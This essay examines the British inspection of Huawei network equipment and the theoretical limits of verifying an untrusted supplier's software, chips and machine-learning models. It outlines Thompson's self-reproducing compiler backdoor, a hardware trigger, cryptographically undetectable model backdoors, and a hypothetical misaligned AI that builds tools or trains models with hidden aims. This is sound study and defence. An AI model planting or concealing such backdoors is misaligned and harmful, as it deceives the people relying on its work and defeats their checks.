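The inspectors were Huawei employees, which had worried the parliamentary committee, so the Board had the accountancy firm Ernst & Young audit HCSEC's independence every year at the British government's expense. The auditors checked whether Huawei's headquarters could influence HCSEC through its budget, hiring, purchasing, reports or choice of products, or by withholding code and equipment.

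Ernst & Young repeatedly concluded that the safeguards worked, though it also recorded lapses. In 2019, three reports on minor flaws reached Huawei before the NCSC or the operators had formally received them. In 2020, Huawei delivered six of nine requested pieces of hardware late, though the HCSEC Oversight Board did not think the delays had harmed HCSEC's work. That December, Huawei let the letter giving HCSEC's director authority over money and staff expire before issuing a new one. A contractual matter also limited the NCSC's choice of products to inspect in 2020, and the Board objected to this in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021).

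Ernst & Young's audits did not assess the inspectors' competence or whether an outsider could get into HCSEC's building or computers. The NCSC assessed the inspectors' competence itself and regularly called them world-class, but it was judging a programme it directed.

The inspectors' findings are better evidence of their independence than the audits are. Although Huawei paid them, they documented faults that embarrassed the company around the world, so the committee's fear that they would be lenient with their employer looks mistaken, at least for ordinary defects. Nobody tested whether they would have recognised a flaw that a skilled intelligence service had hidden.

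### How the Board lost confidence

In its 2016 report, the Board advised the government that HCSEC had provided assurance that any risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". But HCSEC had already found that Huawei's code, though improving, was below good industry practice. The code contained a lot of duplication and used functions that copy text without checking whether it will fit. A small change in a version number could hide a large change in the code. Three of the flaws HCSEC discovered in 2015 were serious enough to need special action in working networks.

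The Board could be this positive about mediocre code because it was mainly judging the inspection arrangements. It trusted HCSEC to find the flaws and Huawei to fix them. In July 2018 it reduced its verdict to limited assurance because of Huawei, while still praising HCSEC.

One reason was that HCSEC could not show that the source code it read was the code running in British networks. Another was that Huawei had built an old operating system from an outside company into many of its products. Its maker would stop routine support in 2020, but Huawei planned to keep the products going for longer. All the programs on this operating system shared the same memory, so an attacker who found a flaw in any one of them could take over the rest. The NCSC found the problem, which Huawei had not identified, while reviewing Huawei's management of outside software in September 2017.

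The HCSEC Oversight Board was harsher in March 2019. It saw no material progress on the problems it had raised the year before. HCSEC had reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators during 2018, and the NCSC now described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence. The Board could offer even limited assurance only because HCSEC's work had given a fairly good understanding of the defects in existing equipment. New Huawei products would be harder to manage, because its teams worked so differently that findings about one product might not apply to another.

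In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*, the Board again gave limited assurance that the risks would stay manageable in the long term. It noted that this did not mean British networks had become more vulnerable than the year before.

| Report | Year examined | Product evaluations | Solution evaluations | The Board's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCSEC Oversight Board, May 2016 | 2015 | 10 | 4 | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
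| HCSEC Oversight Board, July 2018 | 2017 | 27 | 3 | Limited assurance |
| HCSEC Oversight Board, March 2019 | 2018 | 39 | 3 | Limited assurance; no material progress |
| HCSEC Oversight Board, September 2020 | 2019 | 42 | 4 | Limited assurance; limited progress |
| HCSEC Oversight Board, June 2021 | 2020 | 24 | 5 | Individual problems fixed; no overall improvement in quality |

Product evaluations fell in 2020 because the pandemic kept staff out of the secure building for part of the year.

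### Matching the source code to the running software

Network equipment runs binaries, which are files of machine instructions that a compiler and other tools produce from source code. HCSEC read the source code, while operators installed binaries that Huawei had built in China. If the binaries did not match the source code, the inspectors might be studying the wrong program. The XZ Utils attacker exploited a gap of this kind.

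The British answer was a test called binary equivalence, which shows that the software running in the network matches what the inspected source code produces when compiled. It works like this:

1. Huawei gives HCSEC the complete source code for a product, along with the compilers, scripts and settings it used to build it.
2. HCSEC builds the product again in Banbury.
3. HCSEC compares its binary with the one that Huawei released in China. The two need not be identical, because a build may record the time at which it ran, for instance, but HCSEC must be able to explain the differences.
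4. HCSEC checks that the binary in the operator's network is the one it has compared.

HCSEC first tried this in 2011 and could not complete the first step. A team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only the source code for features that British operators had bought. A supplier might plausibly do this to save trouble, and the Board did not allege deliberate obstruction. Huawei did not promise to hand over all the code until December 2016. It finished doing so in 2017, ahead of schedule, and HCSEC noticed that every new package contained more code than the old one. HCSEC therefore did not have all the code it was supposed to be inspecting when the Board gave its favourable verdict in 2016.

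Access to the full code revealed a deeper problem. Huawei's own engineers could not reliably build the same product twice. HCSEC and Huawei worked extensively on four trial products, but by July 2018 they had succeeded with only one, a piece of broadband equipment. No British operator could install that version because it depended on other software that their networks lacked. The Board then asked HCSEC to find out what was going wrong, and HCSEC found three main causes.

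Huawei compiled its software on virtual machines, which are simulated computers that should be clean at the start of every build. Many of them still contained source code and other material from earlier work. This material could end up in a finished product without appearing in the source code that HCSEC received, either by accident or because somebody had put it there deliberately.

Huawei also used old compilers that their makers no longer supported. Some could produce different output each time from the same source code, and others optimised a program differently depending on the machine's settings. So when HCSEC's binary differed from Huawei's, it was hard to tell whether the source code or the compiler had caused the difference.

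The last cause was poor version control, which should let engineers know which version of each component went into a product. Huawei's teams kept their code in different ways, and a product could contain several copies of the same component. Two copies with the same version number could differ significantly, and a new release of a product sometimes contained an older version of a component than the previous release had.

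Because of all this, the HCSEC Oversight Board had little confidence that Huawei itself understood what was in any particular build. Even if Huawei's managers sincerely promised that a product contained no backdoor, they were in a poor position to know, which limited how much the promise could reassure anyone.

HCSEC had described many of these faults in a report in 2016, and Huawei had rejected the findings. Later work confirmed that the faults were real and affected product lines across the company. Huawei's managers may have been misleading the inspectors, or may not have known how their own engineers worked. Either way, Huawei was wrong, even though it had far better access to the facts than HCSEC did. If the British authorities had deferred to Huawei about its own products, they would have dropped a correct finding.

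By early 2019 the NCSC and HCSEC thought it would be better to redesign Huawei's build process from scratch than to keep forcing individual products through the test. HCSEC had verified eight product builds by the end of 2019, and Huawei committed to supplying verifiable builds of all the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020. But the NCSC doubted that this progress would last, because Huawei was still treating repeatable builds as a special project for Britain, whereas a well-run software company produces them as part of its normal work.

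Even a perfect match would have had limited value, as the Board acknowledged, because it would not have shown that the software was secure or well made. If someone writes a backdoor into the source code, the compiler includes it in the binary and the two still match. Binary equivalence only shows that inspectors are reading the right program, and they still have to understand it.

### Two versions of a base station

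At a meeting in Shanghai in June 2018, the Board asked HCSEC to compare two major versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base station, the equipment on a mast that connects phones to the network. Huawei had intended the later version to include all its recent improvements, so the comparison was a reasonable test of whether the company could get better.

HCSEC looked at how Huawei used OpenSSL, a widely used free software library that encrypts connections. OpenSSL often handles data from untrusted sources, so it needs to be kept up to date, which is much easier if a product contains only one copy. The earlier version of the base-station software contained 70 full copies of four OpenSSL versions and 304 partial copies of 14 versions. The later one had 6 full copies of two versions and 17 partial copies of three.

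This was a big improvement, but the later software still appeared to contain code with 10 publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006. It still had fragments of ten different versions of OpenSSL, along with OpenSSL files that Huawei's engineers had modified. An engineer repairing a newly discovered OpenSSL flaw would first have had to find all of these pieces.

HCSEC also examined how the software handled memory. A program sets aside space for a piece of data. If it copies in something longer without checking the length, the extra data overwrites adjacent memory, and an attacker who controls that data can sometimes take over the program. Programmers avoid this by using safer versions of the copying functions, which take the size of the space as an extra input and do not copy anything too long to fit. Huawei's coding rules had required safe practices since 2013. HCSEC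 counted the calls to both kinds of function in the binary for a circuit board that handles traffic from outside the network.

| Function family | What the functions do | Calls to safe versions | Calls to unsafe versions | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| memcpy | Copy a block of memory | Over 5,000 | Over 600 | About 11% |
| strcpy | Copy a piece of text | Over 1,400 | Over 400 | About 22% |
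| sprintf | Assemble text from several values | Over 2,000 | Almost 200 | About 9% |

An unsafe call isn't always a vulnerability, because the programmer may have checked the length elsewhere. But with more than 1,200 unsafe calls on a board exposed to outsiders, Huawei's engineers had many chances to miss a check, and the old operating system had few defences to limit the damage if they did.

The most troubling discovery was that some of the supposedly safe functions did not check whether data would fit in the available space. HCSEC found macros, which are instructions to replace one piece of code with another just before compilation. When a programmer called a function with "safe" in its name and supplied the size of the space, a macro discarded the size and called the ordinary unsafe function. Another macro called a function that was safe, but passed it the length of the incoming data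 instead of the size of the space. The function then compared that length with itself, so it would approve a copy of any length.

The first kind of macro could mislead someone reading the source code, but it did not affect HCSEC's count, because the binary contained the unsafe function under its real name. Calls through the second kind probably looked safe even in the binary, so the percentages in the table may be too low. The HCSEC Oversight Board thought some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". Developers had also switched off warnings from automated checking tools where they should not have.

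Huawei had ordered its developers to stop using unsafe functions, and they probably renamed some instead because that was much quicker than rewriting thousands of lines of code. But the new names made the code look safer than it was, and inspectors who relied on them would have been misled.

### A serious flaw and an odd repair

In 2019 HCSEC found critical vulnerabilities in Huawei's fixed-access products, the equipment that connects homes and offices to the network by cable. The faulty code, which interpreted incoming messages, was very badly written and reachable from ordinary users' connections. The old operating system lacked modern defences, which made the vulnerabilities more serious. British operators had to take what the Board called extraordinary action to protect themselves.

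Huawei patched the vulnerabilities on time, but in doing so its engineers added a command that could switch off the product's additional layers of protection. The HCSEC Oversight Board blamed this on poor repair procedures and "a complete lack of security awareness". The NCSC required Huawei to rewrite the message-handling code completely and redesign the product's security. Huawei updated a significant amount of the code during 2019 but did not complete the rewrite. By the end of 2020 it had rewritten some more of the code and, according to the Board, fixed all the vulnerabilities.

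A supplier's habits can also easily overload its inspectors. In the same year, four British operators were using Huawei's new 5G base station, but they had five different versions of its software between them, so HCSEC had to analyse all five. Huawei claimed that the versions belonged to a single product line that it sold worldwide. The NCSC saw no evidence of this, which meant that HCSEC could not rely on inspections in other countries. HCSEC also expected to spend more time on hardware as Huawei replaced American components because of sanctions.

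Work to deal with the old operating system in the networks began eighteen months after the NCSC identified the problem. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 per cent of the affected circuit boards. They dealt with another 35 per cent in 2020, and 23 per cent reached the end of their supported life, which left about a quarter still in use. The Board considered the progress in 2020 remarkable for a pandemic year, since engineers often had to visit the equipment in person.

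In its 2021 report, the Board recorded that Huawei had effectively repaired every vulnerability HCSEC reported during 2020. But it still found "no overall improvement" towards the quality the NCSC expected, because HCSEC kept finding problems similar to the old ones. Huawei fixed the problems inspectors pointed out but showed little sign of changing how it produced software. A builder that promptly fixes every reported problem may therefore have improved only the parts that someone has inspected.

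### Carelessness and cover

In both 2019 and 2020 the NCSC said it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. It regarded them as basic engineering failures that many different attackers could exploit. This reading of the evidence is sensible because an intelligence service would want a flaw that only it could use, whereas anyone could look up the vulnerabilities in an old copy of OpenSSL. A saboteur would also have no reason to leave Huawei unable to build its own products consistently.

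The defects were still dangerous, because an attacker who knew about them and could reach the equipment might be able to read users' traffic or shut down part of a network. Most British operators had designed their networks to make such equipment hard to reach, and the NCSC knew of no case in Britain where anyone had exploited the vulnerabilities described in the HCSEC Oversight Board's 2020 report.

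But messy code is also a good place to hide a backdoor. If HCSEC reports several hundred flaws in a year and one is a length check that somebody left out on purpose, it will look just like the rest. A saboteur might also want a macro that disguises an unsafe function or a command that disables a product's defences. In a tidy organisation, either would be suspicious enough for someone to ask who had added it and why. The NCSC wanted Huawei's records to link every binary to the code in it and to the people who wrote that code. Huawei's record-keeping was too unreliable for that, so individual changes would have been difficult to investigate.

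A rough calculation shows how much this reduces the value of a clean inspection. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a product contains a backdoor. If inspectors would discover four out of five backdoors, and they find none, the chance falls to:

(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 0.022

That is about 2 per cent. If the code is so confusing that they would discover only one in five, the same clean result brings the chance down to just 8 per cent:

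(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) ≈ 0.082

The figures are invented, because nobody knows how many backdoors HCSEC would have missed. They illustrate how bad engineering can make people less sure whether there was sabotage without being evidence that there was. Because of the defects in Huawei's code, people should be less reassured by HCSEC's failure to find a backdoor, particularly in products where it had not been able to match the source code to the binary.

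The inspections were much more useful for judging the quality of the equipment. Operators learned about hundreds of flaws that they could repair or work around, and the NCSC knew enough to tell Huawei directly how to fix the equipment, as it did in one case in 2019.

### Huawei's answer

Huawei accepted the criticism of its engineering. The Oversight Board included three Huawei executives, who agreed to the 2019 report along with the other members. The company promised to spend $2 billion over five years to overhaul how it made software.

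The HCSEC Oversight Board had reasons to be sceptical. In September 2018 it had asked Huawei for a plan to repair a single product, the 4G base station. After a one-week extension, Huawei delivered a document that was mostly a general analysis of base-station security. It described how Huawei's development process was meant to work, not the actual practice that HCSEC had been reporting on. The NCSC gave the company another four weeks and saw no real progress. When Huawei then announced the $2 billion, the Board called it a proposed initial budget for activities that Huawei had not yet specified.

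Huawei had made similar promises before. It first committed to better security in a public paper in 2012. In a 2013 paper, it said that keeping outside software in one central store let it manage each component throughout its life. Five years later HCSEC counted the 70 copies of OpenSSL. The Board therefore wanted to see lasting improvement across several versions of several products, because one good build would prove very little.

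By the end of 2019, the second year of the programme, the NCSC had still not seen a credible plan or a reasonable breakdown of the money. The 5G equipment was slightly better than the 4G equipment, but the serious vulnerabilities of 2019 were in a product that had already been through the programme. The NCSC suspected that Huawei was making repairs to satisfy the British without changing how the whole company worked. The NCSC estimated that such a large change would take about five years at best, so the lack of results after two years did not prove that the programme would fail.

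Huawei's other defence was that outsiders examined its products more closely than any other vendor's. Inspectors who spent ten years taking apart Ericsson or Nokia equipment might have found a lot of bad code there too. The Board largely accepted that Huawei faced closer scrutiny, describing British oversight of the company as "arguably the toughest and most rigorous in the world". The Board's remit covered only Huawei, and it published no comparable figures for any rival. The NCSC expected new British security legislation to improve every vendor's equipment, which suggests it did not think the others were faultless.

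This is a good objection to any claim that Huawei's products were worse than its competitors', because a total of several hundred vulnerabilities is meaningless without another company's total. It is a weaker defence of the products themselves. Huawei had broken its own coding rules, left vulnerabilities in place for years after they became public, and been unable to reproduce its own software, all of which would be unacceptable even if Ericsson did the same. But an operator that replaced Huawei with a rival would exchange equipment whose faults it knew in detail for equipment that nobody had inspected as thoroughly.

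## What inspection cannot establish even in principle

HCSEC's inspectors struggled with practical problems, such as untidy code and software that Huawei itself could not build the same way twice. Better engineering could have solved most of these. Computer scientists have also described limits that would remain even if the code were tidy and the inspectors had unlimited time. These results don't show that nobody can ever verify a product from a supplier they distrust, though people sometimes read them that way.

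### A flaw that leaves no trace in the source code

Inspectors usually read source code and trust the compiler that turns it into a binary. *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson's 1984 Turing Award lecture, describes how someone could use the compiler to put a flaw into a program whose source code is clean.

His example used the compiler for the programming language C. Programmers write this compiler in C, and use the existing version to compile the next one. The attack works like this:

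1. The attacker adds a rule to the compiler's source code. Whenever the compiler recognises the Unix login program, it adds a second password that only the attacker knows.
2. The attacker adds another rule for when the compiler recognises its own source code. It then inserts both rules into the new compiler it is producing.
3. The attacker compiles this source code once and installs the result as the official compiler.
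4. The attacker deletes both rules from the source code.

Anyone can now read the source code of the login program and the compiler without finding anything wrong. But the installed compiler still contains both rules, and when it compiles the clean source code of a new compiler, it inserts them into that compiler too. It can only do this if it carries a copy of the rules. To show that such self-copying is possible, Thompson opened the lecture with a short program that prints its own source code.

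Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that an attacker could plant the same kind of flaw in other tools that handle programs, or in a processor's microcode, where it would be almost impossible to detect.

Attackers have used a simpler version of this in practice. Lysne (2018) recounts in *The Huawei and Snowden Questions* how someone in 2015 added malicious code to Xcode, Apple's tool for writing iPhone apps, and put the altered copy on a Chinese file-sharing service. Developers who downloaded it unknowingly built infected apps and distributed them through Apple's App Store.

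A dishonest vendor would have good reasons to insert a backdoor through its compiler. It could still show its source code to suspicious customers, and only a few employees would need to know, because even the engineers who wrote the product would be unaware of the backdoor. A vendor's offer to open its source code, such as Huawei's, is therefore less reassuring than it sounds.

The binary equivalence test in Banbury had the same weakness. HCSEC rebuilt Huawei's products with the compilers that Huawei had used, so a corrupted compiler would have put the same backdoor into both versions, and the two would still have matched. The Oversight Board never reported finding such a compiler, but a match could not have ruled one out.

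### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a reply to Thompson from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted online in 1998. It needs the source code of the suspect compiler and a second compiler that the attacker has not corrupted in the same way. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler was supposedly made by compiling its own source code with itself, there are three steps:

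1. Use the independent compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source code. This produces an intermediate compiler.
2. Use the intermediate compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

The intermediate compiler will probably contain different machine instructions from the suspect one, because two compilers rarely translate a program identically. But if the suspect compiler matches its source code, both implement the same program and should produce the same output from the same input. If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's hidden rules, the final comparison should show a difference, because the independent compiler is unlikely to have added them.

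Wheeler proved formally that a match means the compiler corresponds to its source code, under certain assumptions. The independent compiler must interpret the programming language in the same way, and the suspect compiler's source code must describe a program that always gives the same output for the same input. The independent compiler can be slow, or even contain unrelated malicious code, as long as this doesn't affect the test. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC, and it exposed a small one that another researcher had corrupted on purpose.

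To survive this test, an attacker would have to put the same hidden rules into every compiler the defender might use. The defender could also write a compiler privately and keep it secret until the test. Wheeler argues that the defender therefore has the advantage here, although attackers usually have it in computer security because they need only one weakness.

Like binary equivalence, the method cannot reveal a backdoor in the source code itself. Somebody still has to read the source code carefully, because harmful code can be written to look innocent, and programmers hold contests to do exactly that.

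The test also depends on the second compiler being independent. If people let one AI system write their compilers, their testing tools and their power station software, a match between two of its compilers would prove very little. They would need to keep some tools that the system had never been able to change.

### Why no checker can be right about every program

Judging untrusted software would be much easier if a program could do it automatically. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In the 1950s Henry Rice extended this result to any property of what programs compute, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. Fred Cohen proved a similar result for computer viruses in his 1985 doctoral thesis.

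Lysne gives a short version of Cohen's proof. Suppose somebody claims to have a checker, P, that can read any program and always correctly report whether it spreads like a virus. Someone else can then write a program, Q, that uses P to examine Q's own code and does the opposite of what P predicts:

Q: if P reports that Q spreads, stop; otherwise, spread.

Suppose a checker P could always tell whether a program spreads. Someone could then write a program Q that runs P on its own code, stops without spreading if P reports that it spreads, and spreads if P reports that it doesn't. P would be wrong in both cases, so a checker that is always right cannot exist. The same argument works for any other behaviour, such as copying calls to a foreign server or shutting down when a certain message arrives.

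This rules out any single procedure that always finishes and judges every program correctly. It doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to judge, because the proof constructs a different Q for each checker, and another checker might judge that Q correctly. Engineers do prove things about individual programs.

A checker can also avoid the problem by approving only programs it can prove safe and rejecting all others, including many harmless ones. This would be intolerable for a virus scanner on a home computer, but a government buying network equipment could tell vendors to write software that passes. Lysne similarly argues that a buyer can accept many false alarms if a vendor would find it hard to build a malicious product that passes.

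Turing's proof assumes a machine with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Researchers have shown that some restricted versions of the malware problem are solvable when memory is limited, but Lysne thinks this makes little practical difference because the known methods could take a thousand years or more on a program of realistic size.

These theorems had little to do with HCSEC's difficulties, which came from the amount of messy code that people had to read. Inspectors could have established far more about a much smaller and cleaner product, even within the limits Turing proved.

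### Equipment from an untrusted vendor

Lysne, a computer scientist at the Simula Research Laboratory in Norway, wrote the fullest study of whether a buyer can verify electronic equipment when the vendor itself is under suspicion. Most security research assumes that the vendor is on the customer's side against outsiders, and many of its methods stop working without that assumption. Malware scanners, for instance, look for code that doesn't belong in a clean system, but if the vendor built the malicious code into the product, there is no clean copy to compare it with.

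For software, Lysne concluded that inspectors would have to study the machine instructions, because the source code might not match them. Specialists have good tools for this, but the tools come nowhere near covering a whole system. Inspectors can also run the equipment in an isolated laboratory and watch it, but only for a limited time, and a hidden function might wait for a signal from outside or check whether it is in a laboratory before doing anything.

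Chips are even harder to inspect. Lysne describes an experiment in which researchers created a backdoor by adding 1,341 logic gates, the basic components of a digital circuit, to a processor design. The extra gates checked incoming network traffic for a packet with a particular checksum, a number calculated from its contents. When that packet arrived, the chip installed its contents as new internal software, which let the attacker log in with full control. A modern processor has tens of millions of gates, so the addition would be fewer than one in 7,000. The designers might not know about it, because either the software that turns their design into a circuit or the factory could add the gates.

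Wheeler thought diverse double-compiling could in theory work for chips, but it would require a way to establish that two chips are the same. Inspectors would need powerful microscopes, and real chips have small defects that make two chips of the same design look different. Manufacturers often keep the final layout secret even from the chip's designers. A successful test would also cover only the chip tested, and the next one from the same factory might be different.

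Even a successful inspection would be out of date after the next update. Owners can't refuse all updates, because their equipment has to support new standards and withstand new kinds of attack.

Lysne concluded in 2018 that verifying such equipment "is not feasible given the current state of the art". He pointed out that honest vendors therefore also have no way to prove that their products contain nothing hidden. An innocent company would have failed to clear its name too, so Huawei's failure to do so was not evidence against it.

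Lysne thought the most promising approach was to limit the damage any one supplier could do. An operator can buy from several vendors, give each one's equipment access to only part of the information, and have backup equipment ready to take over if some shuts down. Strong encryption also stops untrusted equipment from reading the traffic it carries, if a trustworthy supplier made the encryption devices. But encryption doesn't protect against a kill switch, a hidden means of turning equipment off remotely.

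Limiting the damage is expensive because the operator must buy spare equipment and maintain several kinds. Most existing techniques also come from research on accidental faults, which usually affect a few components at a time. A hostile vendor could disable all its equipment at once, so a spare from the same vendor would not help. But the big advantage of this approach over inspection is that it can work against backdoors nobody has found.

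### Undetectable backdoors in machine-learning models

Machine-learning models present an additional problem because no source code explains their decisions. Their behaviour comes mostly from large sets of numbers that a computer adjusts during training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines what a dishonest company could hide in a model it trained for a customer.

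In one example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly, perhaps by changing the last few digits of the amount requested. It could sell this service to customers who would otherwise be refused.

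One result in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" applies to any model, such as one that a company supplies to a customer for judging loan applications. It relies on digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can check. The company builds a signature check into the model, and the model changes its answer when an application contains a valid signature. If nobody can forge the signatures, a customer who only submits applications and looks at the answers has no feasible way to find even one on which the altered model differs from the original. A customer who opens up the model may still recognise the check.

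The other result covers customers who can see everything, including the model's numbers and the training data. The dishonest company runs the normal training method on honest data, but secretly chooses the starting numbers that are supposed to be random. No efficient test can then distinguish the model from an honest one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for a method called Random Fourier Features, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe. They also proved it for simple neural networks with one hidden layer of random units, assuming that it is hard to find a tightly connected group of points planted in a large random network.

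The theorem covers models much simpler than the large language models that now write software, so it is not a proof about every AI system. It also concerns a trainer who deliberately hides a backdoor and keeps the key. A misaligned AI might have acquired its aims by accident during training, without anyone using cryptography to conceal them. Experiments on hidden objectives in language models are better evidence about that case. But an AI system that trained other models for people would be in the same position as a dishonest company doing so, and the theorem would then be a good reason not to rely on inspecting the finished models.

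The 2022 paper also covers some defences. The customer could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the company had followed the training method. This would be costly and would work only if the customer already knew which method to use. Further training might damage a backdoor, but the signature-based kind can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt the secret alterations, unless the attacker knows how much noise to expect and makes the alterations larger.

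Two years later, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that a backdoor can sometimes be removed without being detected. The paper compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. Its simplest example is a program that adds numbers, wrapping around to zero at some limit, and gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add x and y safely, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. The u cancels out, leaving x + y.

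This takes three calls to the program. If their errors are independent, all three are correct with probability:

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.61

The user can make an error very unlikely by repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer. The user never learns which of the original inputs were bad. The same idea can protect against a backdoor that affects one chosen input, because the user queries the model on other, randomly chosen inputs and works out the answer from those.

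The method works because addition has a known structure that links the answer for one input to the answers for others. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that versions of it work when the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of a class of yes-or-no functions that includes simple decision trees. They call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could one day help real models. Writing software or designing a factory has no obvious structure like this, so there is no comparable way yet to clean the work of an AI builder.

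### Products built for checking

These negative results matter most when a buyer accepts an arbitrary product and then searches it for hidden intentions. They matter much less if the buyer decides in advance what the supplier must demonstrate and rejects any product that falls short. The supplier then has to make the product easy to check, and the buyer doesn't need to work out what the supplier wants.

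Formal verification is the most rigorous way to do this. Engineers state precisely what a program must or must not do, then prove mathematically that it complies. Lysne was particularly interested in proof-carrying code, in which the supplier delivers the proof with the program. Finding a proof can take a lot of work, but a fairly simple program can check it. A false proof fails the check, so the buyer doesn't have to trust the supplier to rely on the proof. Undecidability is not an obstacle, because the checker only has to confirm the proof it is given, not work out whether an arbitrary program is safe.

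For example, a buyer could demand proof that a program never writes data outside the memory set aside for it. Such a proof would have ruled out the overflows that worried HCSEC in Huawei's base station, whatever names the developers gave to their unsafe functions. But a program can accept a secret password without misusing memory, so the proof would not have ruled that out. The buyer is assured only of the properties that were proved, and it is hard to list everything that network equipment must never do.

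Most proofs concern source code, so the buyer also needs a compiler that carries the proof over to the machine instructions. A proof about a chip's design can't guarantee that the factory made the chip correctly. In 2018 Lysne considered whole systems too complex for formal methods, and expected proof-carrying code to be affordable only for a small, critical part of a system. AI systems that write proofs might reduce this cost considerably. The buyer wouldn't have to trust these systems if people wrote the requirements and kept control of the proof checker.

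Reproducible builds are an easier but more limited measure. A build is reproducible if anybody who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical program, so outsiders can check that nobody added anything along the way. The supplier mainly has to keep exact records of its tools and settings and remove variable details such as the time of compilation. That can still be difficult. Wheeler had trouble recreating the version of the GCC compiler distributed with Fedora Linux, even with help from Red Hat, the company behind Fedora.

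Few customers would want to repeat a build themselves. Wheeler suggested that trusted organisations could do it for them and publish digital fingerprints of the programs that matched their source code. In the XZ Utils case, building the program from the public source code and comparing it with the distributed version would probably have revealed a difference, because the script that activated the backdoor was only in the download package. The attacker could have put the script in the public code instead, but more people might then have seen it.

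A buyer can require a new proof and a reproducible build for every update, and set its equipment to reject updates that come without them. This would address one way a supplier could later turn against its customers. But no proof about the code would prevent the supplier from misusing a remote login the buyer had given it, or from refusing to repair the equipment.

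## Law, motive and the exclusion decisions of 2020

No inspection or proof could settle whether the Chinese government might one day order Huawei to misuse its access to the networks. Governments therefore also considered what Chinese law could require the company to do, who controlled it, and how well they could manage without it.

### China's National Intelligence Law

China's National Intelligence Law took effect in June 2017. Under Article 7, every organisation and citizen must support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and must keep secret whatever they learn about it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies request this help, and Article 10 lets them operate abroad as well as in China. Under Article 28, people who obstruct the agencies can be detained for up to 15 days or prosecuted.

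Huawei denied that any of this could make it act against its customers. In 2018 its Chinese lawyers, Zhong Lun, told the American telecoms regulator that no Chinese law allowed the state to make a manufacturer put backdoors in its equipment. Defenders of the company also pointed to Article 8, which requires the agencies to respect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, said he would refuse an order to spy.

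Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied in 2019 that the wording mattered much less than Huawei's lawyers suggested, because a Chinese company could not expect a court to protect it from the security agencies. The duty of secrecy in Article 7 also weakens Ren's promise, because if Huawei gave in to an order, it would break the law by telling its customers.

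Other states can compel companies too. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers require telecoms operators to help with surveillance, though a senior judge has to approve the order. But Western governments worried that Huawei would have little chance of contesting an order, and that the order would come from a state that was already attacking their networks.

The law made little difference to the British authorities because they already assumed that China could compel Huawei to do anything, including to build in hidden functions. In the UK Government's evidence to the House of Commons Defence Committee in 2020, the NCSC explained that it had assumed this since Huawei arrived in 2003. It had seen no specific evidence that China had used this power in Britain.

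The NCSC also pointed out that the law applied to everyone in China, including thousands of people who worked there for Western vendors. It argued that the legal objection, if applied consistently, would probably exclude every vendor from 5G. This argument goes too far, because a Chinese agency that recruits a few Ericsson engineers in China still has to get their work past colleagues and auditors in Sweden, whereas an order to Huawei's headquarters might enlist the people who run the audits. The NCSC itself distinguished between a company under hostile direction and a company with hostile employees, and it made only the second assumption about Western vendors.

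### Who owns Huawei

Huawei describes itself as a private company owned by its employees. In *Who Owns Huawei?* (2019), Clarke and the economist Christopher Balding used the company's public records to dispute this. A holding company owned all of Huawei. Ren held about 1 per cent of the holding company, and a body called a trade union committee held the rest. Employees had "virtual" shares that gave them part of the profits, but they could not sell these shares to outsiders and had to give them up when they left. Clarke and Balding saw this as a bonus scheme. They added that if the committee was a normal Chinese trade union, the state might effectively control the company, because those unions answer to the Communist Party.

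Huawei replied that the committee was only a legal vehicle for the employees' shares and had nothing to do with ordinary union work. Employees with shares elected representatives, who elected the board. Outsiders had no good way to check how free these elections were.

According to a record of a House of Commons debate published by the MP Richard Drax, Damian Green said he had heard a Huawei director compare the company to John Lewis, a British retailer owned by its staff. Green called the comparison absurd.

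Ownership probably mattered less than either side suggested. Even if employees had owned Huawei entirely, its headquarters, factories and most of its managers would still have been in China, where the state could put pressure on them. State ownership would have made it easier for officials to issue orders, and perhaps given them more reason to expect obedience. But Huawei's vagueness about who controlled it made its assurances harder to assess, because customers could not tell who would have to keep them.

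### Australia's ban and the argument about the core

On 23 August 2018 the Australian government told phone companies not to rely on 5G vendors "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government". Extrajudicial directions are orders that no court has approved. Ministers named no company, but Huawei announced that the decision banned both it and ZTE, a smaller Chinese manufacturer.

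This test concerned the government Huawei answered to, so the company could not have passed it by behaving well or writing better code. Ministers did not have to show that Huawei had done anything wrong. They may have had the alleged malicious update of 2012 in mind, but the allegation was still secret.

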